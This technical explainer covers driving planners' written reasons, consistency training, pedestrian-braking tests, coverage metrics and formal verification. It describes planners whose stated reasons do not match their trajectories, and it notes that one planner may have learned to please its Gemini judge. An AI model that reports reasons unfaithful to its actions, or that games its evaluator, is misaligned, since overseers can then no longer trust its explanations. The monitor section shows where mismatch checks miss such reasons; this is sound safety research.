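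Blanking the cameras moved Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 3.28 metres, so the three edits that changed the decision moved it only 14 to 19 percent as far. Manalu and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and action weak. Their ORION measurements support the earlier finding, because changing that model's stated decision had no more effect than rewording it.

The percentages are harder to interpret than the distances. The model never received blank images in training, so its plan may change simply because the input is unfamiliar. A figure of 19 percent therefore does not mean that the text accounts for a fifth of the decision.

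### Could all three results be right?

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Nguyen and colleagues | *CausalDriveBench* | Manalu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Simulated streets, mostly empty | One real junction | A set of 349 real events |
| Inserted text | Orders to brake or accelerate | Five conflicting reasons | Edits of the model's own reason |
| Measure | Distance ahead, distance driven, collisions | Plotted trajectories, compared qualitatively | Average distance between trajectories |
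| Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 | Strong | None visible | 14 to 19 percent of blanking the cameras |

Two of the results are closer than the words "strong" and "weak" suggest. If Alpamayo 1.5 responds to a braking text with a constant extra deceleration, a difference of 0.391 metres after two seconds corresponds to about 0.2 m/s². Over 6.4 seconds, this would produce a difference of 1.3 metres on average and 4.0 metres at the end. Manalu and colleagues measured 0.64 and 2.1 metres for the rewritten decision. The conversion is rough, because some of their edits changed steering instead of braking. Still, the simulated effect is about twice the real one, as expected if it is an upper limit.

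After three seconds, the same deceleration would leave the car only 0.9 metres behind where it would otherwise be. That gap would be easy to miss in a plot that spans tens of metres.

Deleting the reason had almost no effect on Alpamayo 1.5 in either study with real scenes. That seems to conflict with the collisions, but a model with two routes can behave in both ways. In an invented example, let s be the strength of the visual evidence for stopping. Let r be 1 if the reason calls for braking, 0 if there is no reason and −1 if the reason is that the road is clear. The car brakes according to

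brake = s + 0.6r, limited to values from 0 to 1

| Scene | s | Reason to brake | No reason | "Road is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car filling the lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian in plain view | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

When a pedestrian is in plain view, deleting the reason changes nothing, because the image alone is enough to make the car brake fully, but a contradictory reason reduces the braking. When the pedestrian is near the kerb, the same false reason removes the braking altogether. On an empty road, a false reason to stop has a large effect. Although the rule is fixed, how much the text matters depends on the scene.

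The example cannot explain the result in *CausalDriveBench* when the researchers hid both the images and the motion history. The text should then have had its greatest influence, but Alpamayo 1.5 still didn't respond to it. Perhaps the model falls back on a default path when it has so little input. The inserted text may also never have reached the action expert, which reads stored numbers and would not be affected by new words unless the researchers recomputed those numbers. OpenREAD did respond, but that does not rule this out, since a method that works on one model can fail on another. The description of the experiment does not mention checking whether the text reached the action expert.

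Given these doubts and the single scene, the other two studies are better evidence. They suggest that the meaning of the text affects Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory, usually less than the images do, and that this effect is largest when the images are unclear.

### Does the sentence describe the trajectory?

A reason can influence a trajectory and still describe it badly. Manalu and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo 1.5's reasons depend on what is in the picture. They erased the object that the model had named, along with shadows, reflections and glare that might have revealed it, and had the model write a new reason. Across 157 objects, the new reasons never described the erased object as present, so the text does respond to the picture.

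The trajectory did not always change when the model's written reasons did. In one scene, the model had planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

The researchers also checked unedited scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5's reason gave a direction, left or right. The trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, slightly worse than chance. On another dataset, the trajectory of AutoVLA, which writes its reason and actions as one sequence, matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases.

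Manalu and colleagues judged direction from the end of the trajectory and describe no correction for bends, which may make Alpamayo look worse than it is. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) shows a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left but ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading, because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved left, as it had written. Small movements within a lane are easier to misjudge in this way than turns at a junction.

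Yu and colleagues had people check 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5, along with their trajectories. A third of the reasons were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images did not support. Reasons for staying in the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for yielding were reliable in only 3 of 8. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 74 matched the trajectory. This is better than the left-right test result, but it leaves out the reasons that were wrong about the scene.

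The written reason and the trajectory could also change together without one influencing the other. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed R1's sensor inputs and found that trajectories moved 5.3 times as far when the written reason changed as when it didn't. This doesn't prove influence, because a disturbance that hides a pedestrian, for example, could change both outputs directly.

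### Training a model to be consistent

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful. Daniele Gammelli and Marco Pavone supervised the work, and Pavone leads NVIDIA's research group on autonomous vehicles.

The first analysis compared Alpamayo's outputs in 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even when the written reason stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence that the reasons have improved.

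Their remedy was to train a separate planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it outputs a trajectory. A second model, Pinocchio, estimates the probability that each of five pairs is consistent:

1. the image and the description
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the decision
4. the decision and the trajectory
5. the justification and the trajectory

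The planner's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so a single bad step lowers the reward a lot. The sum is −0.53 if all five probabilities are 0.9, but −2.72 if one of them falls to 0.1.

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where none of the training data came from, the results were as follows:

| What the training rewarded | Average trajectory error | Outputs that passed all five checks |
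|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reasons that match an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accuracy and Pinocchio's five checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Consistency improved considerably, while accuracy fell slightly. But the language model Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training examples and judged the final outputs, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. In a sample, Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair.

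The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The new planner both recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6 percent of these scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it means about five scenes rather than three.

Foutter and colleagues explain that if a trajectory depends on the image only through the written steps, every pair must be consistent. But a planner could pass all five checks and still compute the trajectory in a way that bypasses the text. Their strict definition of faithfulness requires an intervention. If an experimenter changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the image shows.

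Alpamayo 1.5 fails to meet this definition whenever it stops for a car even though the inserted text calls for acceleration, but stopping is what a passenger would want. Nguyen and colleagues point out that loose coupling between the text and the driving protects the driving from mistakes in the text but makes the text unreliable as an explanation. Full faithfulness would be dangerous in a planner that hallucinates obstacles or overlooks pedestrians in its reasons.

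### Checking the sentence while the car drives

A mismatch between a stated reason and the planned trajectory can be useful even if nobody knows whether the reason influenced the trajectory. Yu and colleagues built monitors that raise an alarm when the two disagree. The simplest monitor translates both into a fixed set of actions and compares them. A better one gives a language model the reason, the planned positions and speeds, and the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

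With the strongest language model tested, this lane-aware monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches among the 100 reliable reasons and raised false alarms on 4 of the 74 matching pairs. Without lane information, the same model found 18 mismatches and raised 15 false alarms.

Human annotators also judged mismatched trajectories unsafe more often, 7 of 26 compared with 2 of the other 74. The monitor flagged all seven, but also 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. It was not designed to catch the other two unsafe trajectories, in which the car planned the manoeuvre it had described.

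These figures apply only to reasons that people had already found reliable. On the road, nobody removes the other third. If the model wrongly writes that the lane is clear and drives on, the sentence matches the trajectory, so the monitor flags nothing. The monitor would also accept a sentence that had no influence on the trajectory.

### From the sentence back to the weights

A written reason is an output for one scene, and the same sentence can have different effects in different networks. For example, the same words about a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo 1.5's plan far more than R1's. Reading the sentence doesn't reveal this difference, which comes from the weights. They determine what numbers the model stores for the words and how strongly the action expert responds to those numbers.

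The stored numbers may also contain more information than the words. Cosmos-Reason computes them with access to the images, so the numbers for "pedestrian" could include the pedestrian's distance, or even something about a cyclist the sentence doesn't mention. This would be the same problem as leakage in CW-Net's concept scores. To test for it, an experimenter could take two scenes that produced the same sentence, swap the numbers stored for its words, and check whether the trajectories change.

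Alpamayo's written reason is most useful as a hypothesis, because it names an object that an experimenter can immediately remove from the images. Finding the feature for a pedestrian among a planner's activations, by contrast, takes a second network and a great deal of testing. If the model writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian, four runs can separate the direct effect of the images on braking from the effect of the sentence. The experimenter runs the model on images with and without the pedestrian, once with the original sentence and once with a sentence that calls for driving on. The sentence has to be fixed in every run, because the model would otherwise write a new one when the pedestrian disappears.

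## Testing whether a car brakes for pedestrians in the right circumstances

Most cars on the road produce no written explanations of their decisions, and their makers keep the networks private. Anyone with a test track can still change the pedestrian, the lighting or the car's speed and measure the braking. These tests measure context sensitivity, the extent to which braking varies with circumstances that should matter and stays the same when irrelevant ones change.

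### How much braking is enough

A car travelling at speed v can stop within a distance d only if it slows by at least

deceleration = v² / 2d

To stop within 30 metres, a car travelling at 15 m/s must decelerate at 3.75 m/s². A car travelling at 7.5 m/s needs a quarter of that, 0.94 m/s². If the car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking half a second late, it has already covered 7.5 metres and must decelerate at 5.0 m/s² to stop within the remaining 22.5.

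The one-unit network from the first section does not meet this standard. With a pedestrian ahead, its braking is v/10, which doubles when the speed doubles, while the required deceleration quadruples. If engineers calibrated the car's brakes to stop it from 7.5 m/s in exactly 30 metres, it would brake at only 1.88 m/s² from 15 m/s and hit a pedestrian 30 metres ahead at 10.6 m/s. The network also has no input for distance, so at a given speed the car brakes equally hard for a pedestrian 10 or 100 metres away. At these speeds, a removal test would show that the car brakes for pedestrians but would not show that it brakes by the wrong amount.

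The formula applies to a pedestrian who stays in the car's path. Someone who will leave the lane before the car arrives may require only slight braking, and someone walking along the pavement may require none. People have to judge which circumstances should affect braking. A wet road calls for earlier braking, but the colour of a pedestrian's coat should make no difference. Darkness is a good reason to approach more slowly, but it should not make the car brake less for a person in front of it.

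A car that brakes for everything would pass any test with a pedestrian in the road, so the tests also need scenes where the car should keep driving.

### From a description to a pair of tests

Testers usually start with a description, such as "an adult crosses from the near side as the car approaches". They then choose a range for each quantity it doesn't specify. The car might travel at 5 to 20 m/s, and the pedestrian might step out 10 to 60 metres ahead of it and walk at 0.5 to 2 m/s. Each test uses one value from each range, such as 15 m/s, 30 metres and 1.4 m/s.

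The ranges limit what the tests can find. If the pedestrian always steps out at least 20 metres ahead, the tests won't show how the car responds at shorter distances. Ranges can also include tests in which the car cannot stop in time. Stopping within 10 metres from 20 m/s requires a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice what tyres can deliver on a dry road, so a collision in that test is evidence of a bad planner only if the car also failed to slow down.

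A paired test changes one circumstance and keeps the others fixed. Starting from a pedestrian in a black coat, 30 metres ahead of a car at 15 m/s, a tester might make these changes:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Car at 7.5 m/s | Required deceleration falls from 3.75 to 0.94 m/s² |
| White coat | Same braking |
| Pedestrian on the pavement, walking alongside the road | No hard braking |
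| Postbox beside the road instead of the pedestrian | No braking |

Each test needs repeating, because a car's response varies between runs. If braking ranges from 3.5 to 4.1 m/s² across runs with the black coat, a difference of 0.3 m/s² between one run with each coat is not evidence that the coat affected the braking.

### End-to-end planners in staged collisions

Staging near-collisions on public roads would be dangerous, and ordinary recordings contain hardly any. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) created them in *NeuroNCAP* by editing recorded drives. They used drives from nuScenes to train a neural renderer, a network that learns a scene from recordings and draws it from new positions. In each simulation step, the renderer drew the camera images, the planner produced a trajectory, a controller converted the trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model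 computed the car's next position. The renderer then drew the next images from that position.

The researchers designed the scenarios by hand from 14 recorded sequences. They inserted another vehicle so that the car would hit it after about four seconds if neither changed course. Depending on the scenario, the vehicle stood still in the lane, approached head-on or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the vehicle's position, angle and speed.

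The tests covered UniAD and VAD, each with and without a correction step that pushes the planned path away from places the model predicts other objects will occupy. Only UniAD normally includes this step. The tests compared both planners with a simple rule that keeps the car at constant speed and brakes only if the planner's own detections show an object within 2 metres to either side and less than two seconds ahead. At 15 m/s, the car travels 30 metres in two seconds, which is enough room to stop at 3.75 m/s².

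| Share of runs that ended in a collision | Stationary | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network's own plan | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, network's own plan | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

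The stationary vehicle is the best test of braking, because braking alone can prevent the collision. The simple rule avoided more than 90 percent of these collisions using detections from the same networks whose plans usually led to a crash. The networks had therefore detected the vehicle but used that information badly. A direct check of the detections supports this. UniAD detected a stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres away 97 percent of the time, and VAD detected it every time, although the check accepted positions up to 2 metres off.

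Braking cannot prevent a head-on collision, but it can soften one. Ljungbergh and colleagues gave 5 points for avoiding the collision and otherwise up to 4, depending on how much the car reduced the impact speed:

score = 4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed with no reaction)

When the simple rule used UniAD's detections, the car crashed in every head-on run but scored 1.80, which corresponds to hitting the other vehicle at about 55 percent of the speed it would have had without slowing. UniAD's own plan scored 0.10. The 1.6 percent of runs without a collision account for 0.08 of that, so the car hardly slowed in the other runs.

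The rendered images probably don't explain the failures, even though the planners had trained on real ones. When Ljungbergh and colleagues replayed the original drives with rendered images, UniAD's error three seconds ahead rose only from 1.16 to 1.24 metres, and its detection score stayed almost the same. Their explanation, that the planners had never trained on such emergencies, is more convincing, though the renderer did produce visible flaws at very close range.

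The correction step is unreliable. It adjusts each point of the path separately, and in some runs it moved the points in the wrong direction, so the car steered into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

None of these results are about pedestrians. The renderer could handle only rigid objects, so the researchers never used a pedestrian as the hazard.

### Closed-loop results since 2024

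Newer planners do better on this benchmark but still crash often. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a head-on score of 2.38, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction. *Reasoning-VLA* (2025) reports an average score of 2.25 and collisions in 59.4 percent of runs. This collision rate is well below those of UniAD and VAD without correction, but above the 50.7 percent average for VAD with correction. In *ImagiDrive* (2025), letting a planner generate images of the likely future and revise its plan reduced collision rates by 7.34 and 3.67 percent in two comparisons.

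*PrismAD* (2026) was still using the benchmark in July 2026, and the benchmark's hazards were still vehicles. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) describes 20 scenes in which a vehicle either approaches from the side or front or stops in the car's path.

Bench2Drive includes pedestrians, but its main score does not show how a car responds to them. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and, under one of the two scoring protocols in use, 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, while a car that finishes without hitting anyone but is penalized twice for slow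 driving scores 49. The other protocol counts slow driving separately, which raised one planner's score from 65.89 to 73.86.

Braking too much is also a failure of context sensitivity. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) describes a planner that has a separate brake output and scored 65.51 on Bench2Drive. Using the control outputs reduced vehicle collisions from 0.66 to 0.42 per route, which would count as an improvement on a benchmark that measured only collisions. But the car got stuck on 42 routes, and on 26 of them the brake output held it still while its planned trajectory had it moving, mostly at 2 to 3.5 m/s.

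More simulators now reconstruct real scenes, and *Lao Siji* (2026) uses three of them: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. Its AlpaSim tests ran each of 433 scenes once, with the other road users repeating their recorded movements. A replayed pedestrian cannot react to a car that fails to slow, and one run per scene cannot show how much the car's response varies between runs.

### Reflective clothing and three production cars

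The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, used a mannequin to test pedestrian braking in three real cars, all 2023 models (Kidd and Spivey, 2025, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*). Each car had automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. All three systems used cameras, and two also had radar. The question of which circumstances change the braking applies to these driver aids as well as to end-to-end planners.

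Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h at night, with the mannequin crossing from the near or far side. The researchers combined these two crossings with four outfits and three levels of street lighting (0, 10 and 20 lux), which gave 24 conditions with low-beam headlights, and added two conditions with high beams. They ran up to three trials in each condition and measured how much of its speed the car lost before reaching the mannequin. A 100 percent reduction means the car stopped in time.

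| Outfit | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Slowed only with street lighting | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| White | Slowed only with street lighting | 34% on average, with little effect of lighting | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 0% | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 100% in all trials but one |

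The Honda hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its trials, the Mazda in 88 percent and the Subaru in 2 percent. The Subaru came close to the ideal, since its results varied little with clothing or light.

The most informative comparison is between two of the Mazda's results at 20 lux. The car slowed by 84 percent when the mannequin wore black, but did not slow at all when strips were added to the black clothing. Darkness cannot explain the difference, because the light was the same and the strips made the mannequin easier for a person to see. Such strips help human drivers by showing the distinctive way a walking body moves.

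One pair of tests is not enough, because the result can depend on the lighting. The reflective jacket raised the Mazda's speed reduction from 30 to 53 percent without street lighting but lowered it from 84 to 62 percent at 20 lux. Each figure averages at most six trials, and Kidd and Spivey did not test for statistical significance, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The complete lack of response to the strips at every light level is much less likely to be.

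Kidd and Spivey say it is unclear why the strips had this effect, but suggest that the systems may have detected separate pieces instead of a whole human form. They also worry that standard test mannequins encourage manufacturers to design systems that recognise little else.

Other tests show similar variation. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in tests by the motoring association AAA, the systems avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. High-visibility clothing improved the systems' response in some cases and stopped them detecting the pedestrian at all in others. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but results differ widely between cars and conditions.

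### From 24 conditions to 1.28 million

Kidd and Spivey varied three factors. A more thorough tester might try ten speeds, ten distances, five light levels, five outfits and four degrees of occlusion (how much of the pedestrian is hidden). That makes 10 × 10 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 tests. At five minutes each, they would take 104 eight-hour days on a track. Adding seven yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is raining or whether the pedestrian carries an umbrella, would multiply the total by 2⁷ to 1.28 million tests, which would take 12 years of testing around the clock.

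Simulation makes these numbers manageable up to a point. At 20 seconds per test, a thousand simulators running in parallel would finish 1.28 million tests in about seven hours. Adding 20 more yes-or-no factors would increase the time to about 850 years.

Testers can run fewer tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. The ten speeds and ten distances form 100 pairs, so at least 100 tests are necessary, and each test also covers pairs involving the other factors. At least one test would include a reflective jacket at 20 lux. The tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as reflective strips, 20 lux and a pedestrian coming from the far side.

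### What a run of passes can prove

Random sampling avoids the need to test every combination. If a car fails in a fraction p of situations, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce n passes with a probability of 5 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 3 percent. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. This number does not depend on how many factors vary, which is an advantage over testing every combination.

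The upper bound on the failure rate holds only for the mix of situations the tester sampled from. Suppose a car stops for everyone except people wearing reflective strips, and one in 10,000 sampled pedestrians wears them. The car has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure. If it does, the resulting bound of 0.03 percent is correct, because the true rate is 0.01 percent. But the car will fail every time at roadworks where every worker wears strips.

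The tests must also be independent. If a planner passed a hundred runs of one NeuroNCAP scenario with slightly different positions, the 3 percent bound would apply only to small variations of that scenario, not to other streets. The formula does not apply at all if a tester picks the conditions by hand, as Kidd and Spivey did, because those conditions are not a random sample of real traffic.

### Searching for failures

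Failures may be rare but occur under similar conditions, so it can help to use the result of each test to choose the next. Suppose a car at 15 m/s stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead, but not for one 20 metres ahead. The tester tries 30 metres, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the change from failing to passing. Ten of these tests narrow the range containing the boundary to about 2 centimetres, provided there is only one boundary.

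A car travelling at 15 m/s that reacts after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 26.25 metres to stop. If the search finds a boundary of 35 metres, the car is reacting later or braking more gently than that. Repeating the search with the pedestrian in another outfit shows how many metres the change of clothing adds to the boundary, which is a finer comparison than counting collisions.

When a test has many factors to vary, a search program can make small changes to all of them and keep those that bring the car closer to a collision. The number of failures it finds does not estimate how often the car fails in traffic, because the program is designed to find failures. If it finds none, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions in which the car fails.

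Much of the published work on testing neural networks involves searching through images. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepXplore, a program that looks for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. A person doesn't have to supply the right answer, but the program misses mistakes that all the networks share. DeepTest, mentioned in the first section, alters road images in ways that should leave the steering angle about the same, so each original and its altered copy form a paired test.

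### Why counting activated neurons is a poor guide

Both programs also tried to activate as many of the network's units, or neurons, as possible. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced this measure, called neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = units whose activation exceeds a threshold in at least one test / all units

The idea of counting active units comes from ordinary software testing, where testers count the lines of code their tests have run, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. Counting lines is useless for a neural network, since nearly the same lines run whatever the image contains, so counting units seems a natural replacement.

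In the one-unit network, a single test with a pedestrian present and the car moving at 15 m/s activates the only unit, so coverage reaches 100 percent. The test does not reveal that the car also brakes on an empty road above 20 m/s. The same unit causes both the right and the wrong braking, so tests need to show which combinations of inputs activate it.

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one input covers 67 percent of six units with a threshold of 0 and 17 percent with a threshold of 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought coverage close to 100 percent, and notes that failures still appeared after that. In DeepXplore's experiments, by contrast, 10,000 images of handwritten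 digits covered only 58 to 84 percent of the units, depending on the network.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage leads to better tests. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, including two versions of Nvidia's steering network. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of failures found, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

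*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures earlier work credited to high coverage more likely came from searches designed to provoke mistakes. Consistent with this, Yan and colleagues found that a search driven by coverage uncovered fewer defects than one that followed the gradient. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attempt to replicate their result.

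More elaborate measures have not solved the problem. One of them, NLC, measures how widely the units' activations vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a unit activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tester now knows more about the network. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

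Coverage is most defensible as a rough check on how varied the tests are. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Antidote or Placebo?* that several coverage measures tracked the diversity of test inputs for language models in 26 of 33 configurations. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage only 0.32 percent more than inputs with random noise. For pedestrian braking, a list of untested circumstances is more useful than a percentage of units covered, because an engineer can tell which test to add from "no tests with reflective strips at 20 lux" but not from "unit 4,017 never exceeded 0.5".

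### What mileage records add

Crash records from public roads don't depend on testers choosing scenarios, because the scenarios arise in ordinary traffic. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In that distance, they were involved in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, about one per 39 million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas. It weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises it to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

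The 3/n bound is useful for cities where Waymo had no crashes of a given kind. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on its rate is 3/67.1, or 0.045 per million miles, clearly below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, Waymo also had none, but it drove only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the absence of these crashes is weak evidence on its own that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate.

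Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than humans in Austin, where the sample was small.

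The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the IIHS comparison. The cars did not use freeways during the study period, and they often drove empty, so fewer people could be injured in a crash. The second limit matters less for pedestrian injuries, because pedestrians are outside the car.

These records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars seldom injure pedestrians, but they do not show why. A car that detects and yields to each pedestrian could have the same record as one that drives very slowly past every crossing, whether or not anyone is there. The records also do not separate the planner's performance from that of the layers that check it, so a backup may have prevented a collision that the planner would have caused, as with the cyclist in the CW-Net test. Waymo also approves each software release separately, so a total built up over years does not describe a single set of weights.

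Unnecessary braking is harder to see in crash data. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one, so if a car braked for a pedestrian and another car hit it from behind, they counted a rear-end crash. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven ones, which suggests that needless hard braking is not causing many crashes. The crash data do not show how often such braking happens without a crash.

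### What paired tests reveal about reasons

Removing a pedestrian can show that a particular stop depended on that pedestrian, even when nobody can look inside the network. But a single pair of tests can still leave the rule open. Take two invented cars, with braking in m/s²:

| Scene | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Empty crossing | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian on a road without a crossing | 3.75 | 0 |
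| Empty road without a crossing | 0 | 0 |

Removing the pedestrian from the crossing gives the same result for both cars. Only the third row shows that car B brakes for pedestrians on crossings and ignores them elsewhere. A tester can check for such a rule in one run, but may never think to do so without already suspecting it.

Tests of the whole car also cannot locate a fault inside it. When the Mazda failed to slow for the mannequin with the strips, its camera may have produced a poor image, its detector may have missed the mannequin, or a later stage may have rejected a correct detection. Ljungbergh and colleagues could separate these kinds of causes because UniAD and VAD output their detections and the researchers could switch the correction step on and off. This required access to results between the camera and the brake, but no interpretation of the weights. Outside testers usually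 lack the access that manufacturers have to their own cars.

Nobody can test a car in every relevant situation, so knowing the internal reason for its braking decisions is useful for predicting what it will do in untested ones. If the Mazda fails to brake for pedestrians wearing reflective strips because the strips break up the human outline, it should also have trouble with a pedestrian behind railings. If the strips dazzle its camera, a single reflective patch of the same brightness should cause the same failure, and railings should not. Both predictions are easy to test on a track without access to the car's software. The results could rule out one or both explanations, though a third might fit equally well.

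## Proving from the weights how a network will respond

A car can pass any number of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Formal verification uses the weights to calculate what a network can output for every input in a stated range. It can prove that the network meets a requirement throughout that range, find a counterexample that violates the requirement, or run out of time without an answer.

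### Bounds on the one-unit car

The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each input with a range and does the network's arithmetic on the ends of the ranges. Take the braking unit from the first section:

brake = max(0, 2p + v/10 − 2)

Suppose the car must brake for a pedestrian at any speed from 5 to 20 m/s. With p = 1, the 2 and the −2 cancel, leaving v/10, which rises with speed from 0.5 to 2. Calculating it at the lowest and highest speeds is therefore enough to prove that the car brakes at 0.5 or more at every speed in the range.

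Now suppose the car must not brake on an empty road at any speed up to 25 m/s. With p = 0, the sum lies between −2 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 and 0.5 and the proof fails. A speed of 25 m/s is a counterexample, because the output is then 0.5 and the car brakes. If the requirement covers only speeds up to 20 m/s, the sum never exceeds 0 and the proof succeeds.

A failed proof doesn't always come with a counterexample. Let x be a pedestrian's sideways position in metres, from −1 to 1, with 0 in the middle of the lane, and let

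a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), brake = 2 − a − b

Interval bounds put a and b between 0 and 1 and the braking between 0 and 2, so they cannot rule out that the car doesn't brake at all. But x cannot be positive and negative at once, so a and b can never both be 1, and the braking is in fact always between 1 and 2. Interval bounds are sound (whatever they prove is true) but incomplete (they can fail to prove something true). According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the best verifiers are usually incomplete so that they can handle large networks.

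One remedy is to split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the braking lies between 1 and 2. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and the same bounds hold. The car therefore always brakes at 1 or more.

Another remedy is to track how each unit depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. x cancels when these limits are added, so a + b is at most 1 and the braking is at least 1, with no splitting. Zonotopes serve a similar purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by an amount between −1 and 1. Two units that depend on the same amount vary together, which excludes many impossible combinations of values.

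### Forty-five networks for avoiding aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks were meant to replace a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. There were 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous instructions and nine values for the time until the two aircraft would reach the same height. Each had 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scored five options ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system chose the one with the lowest score.

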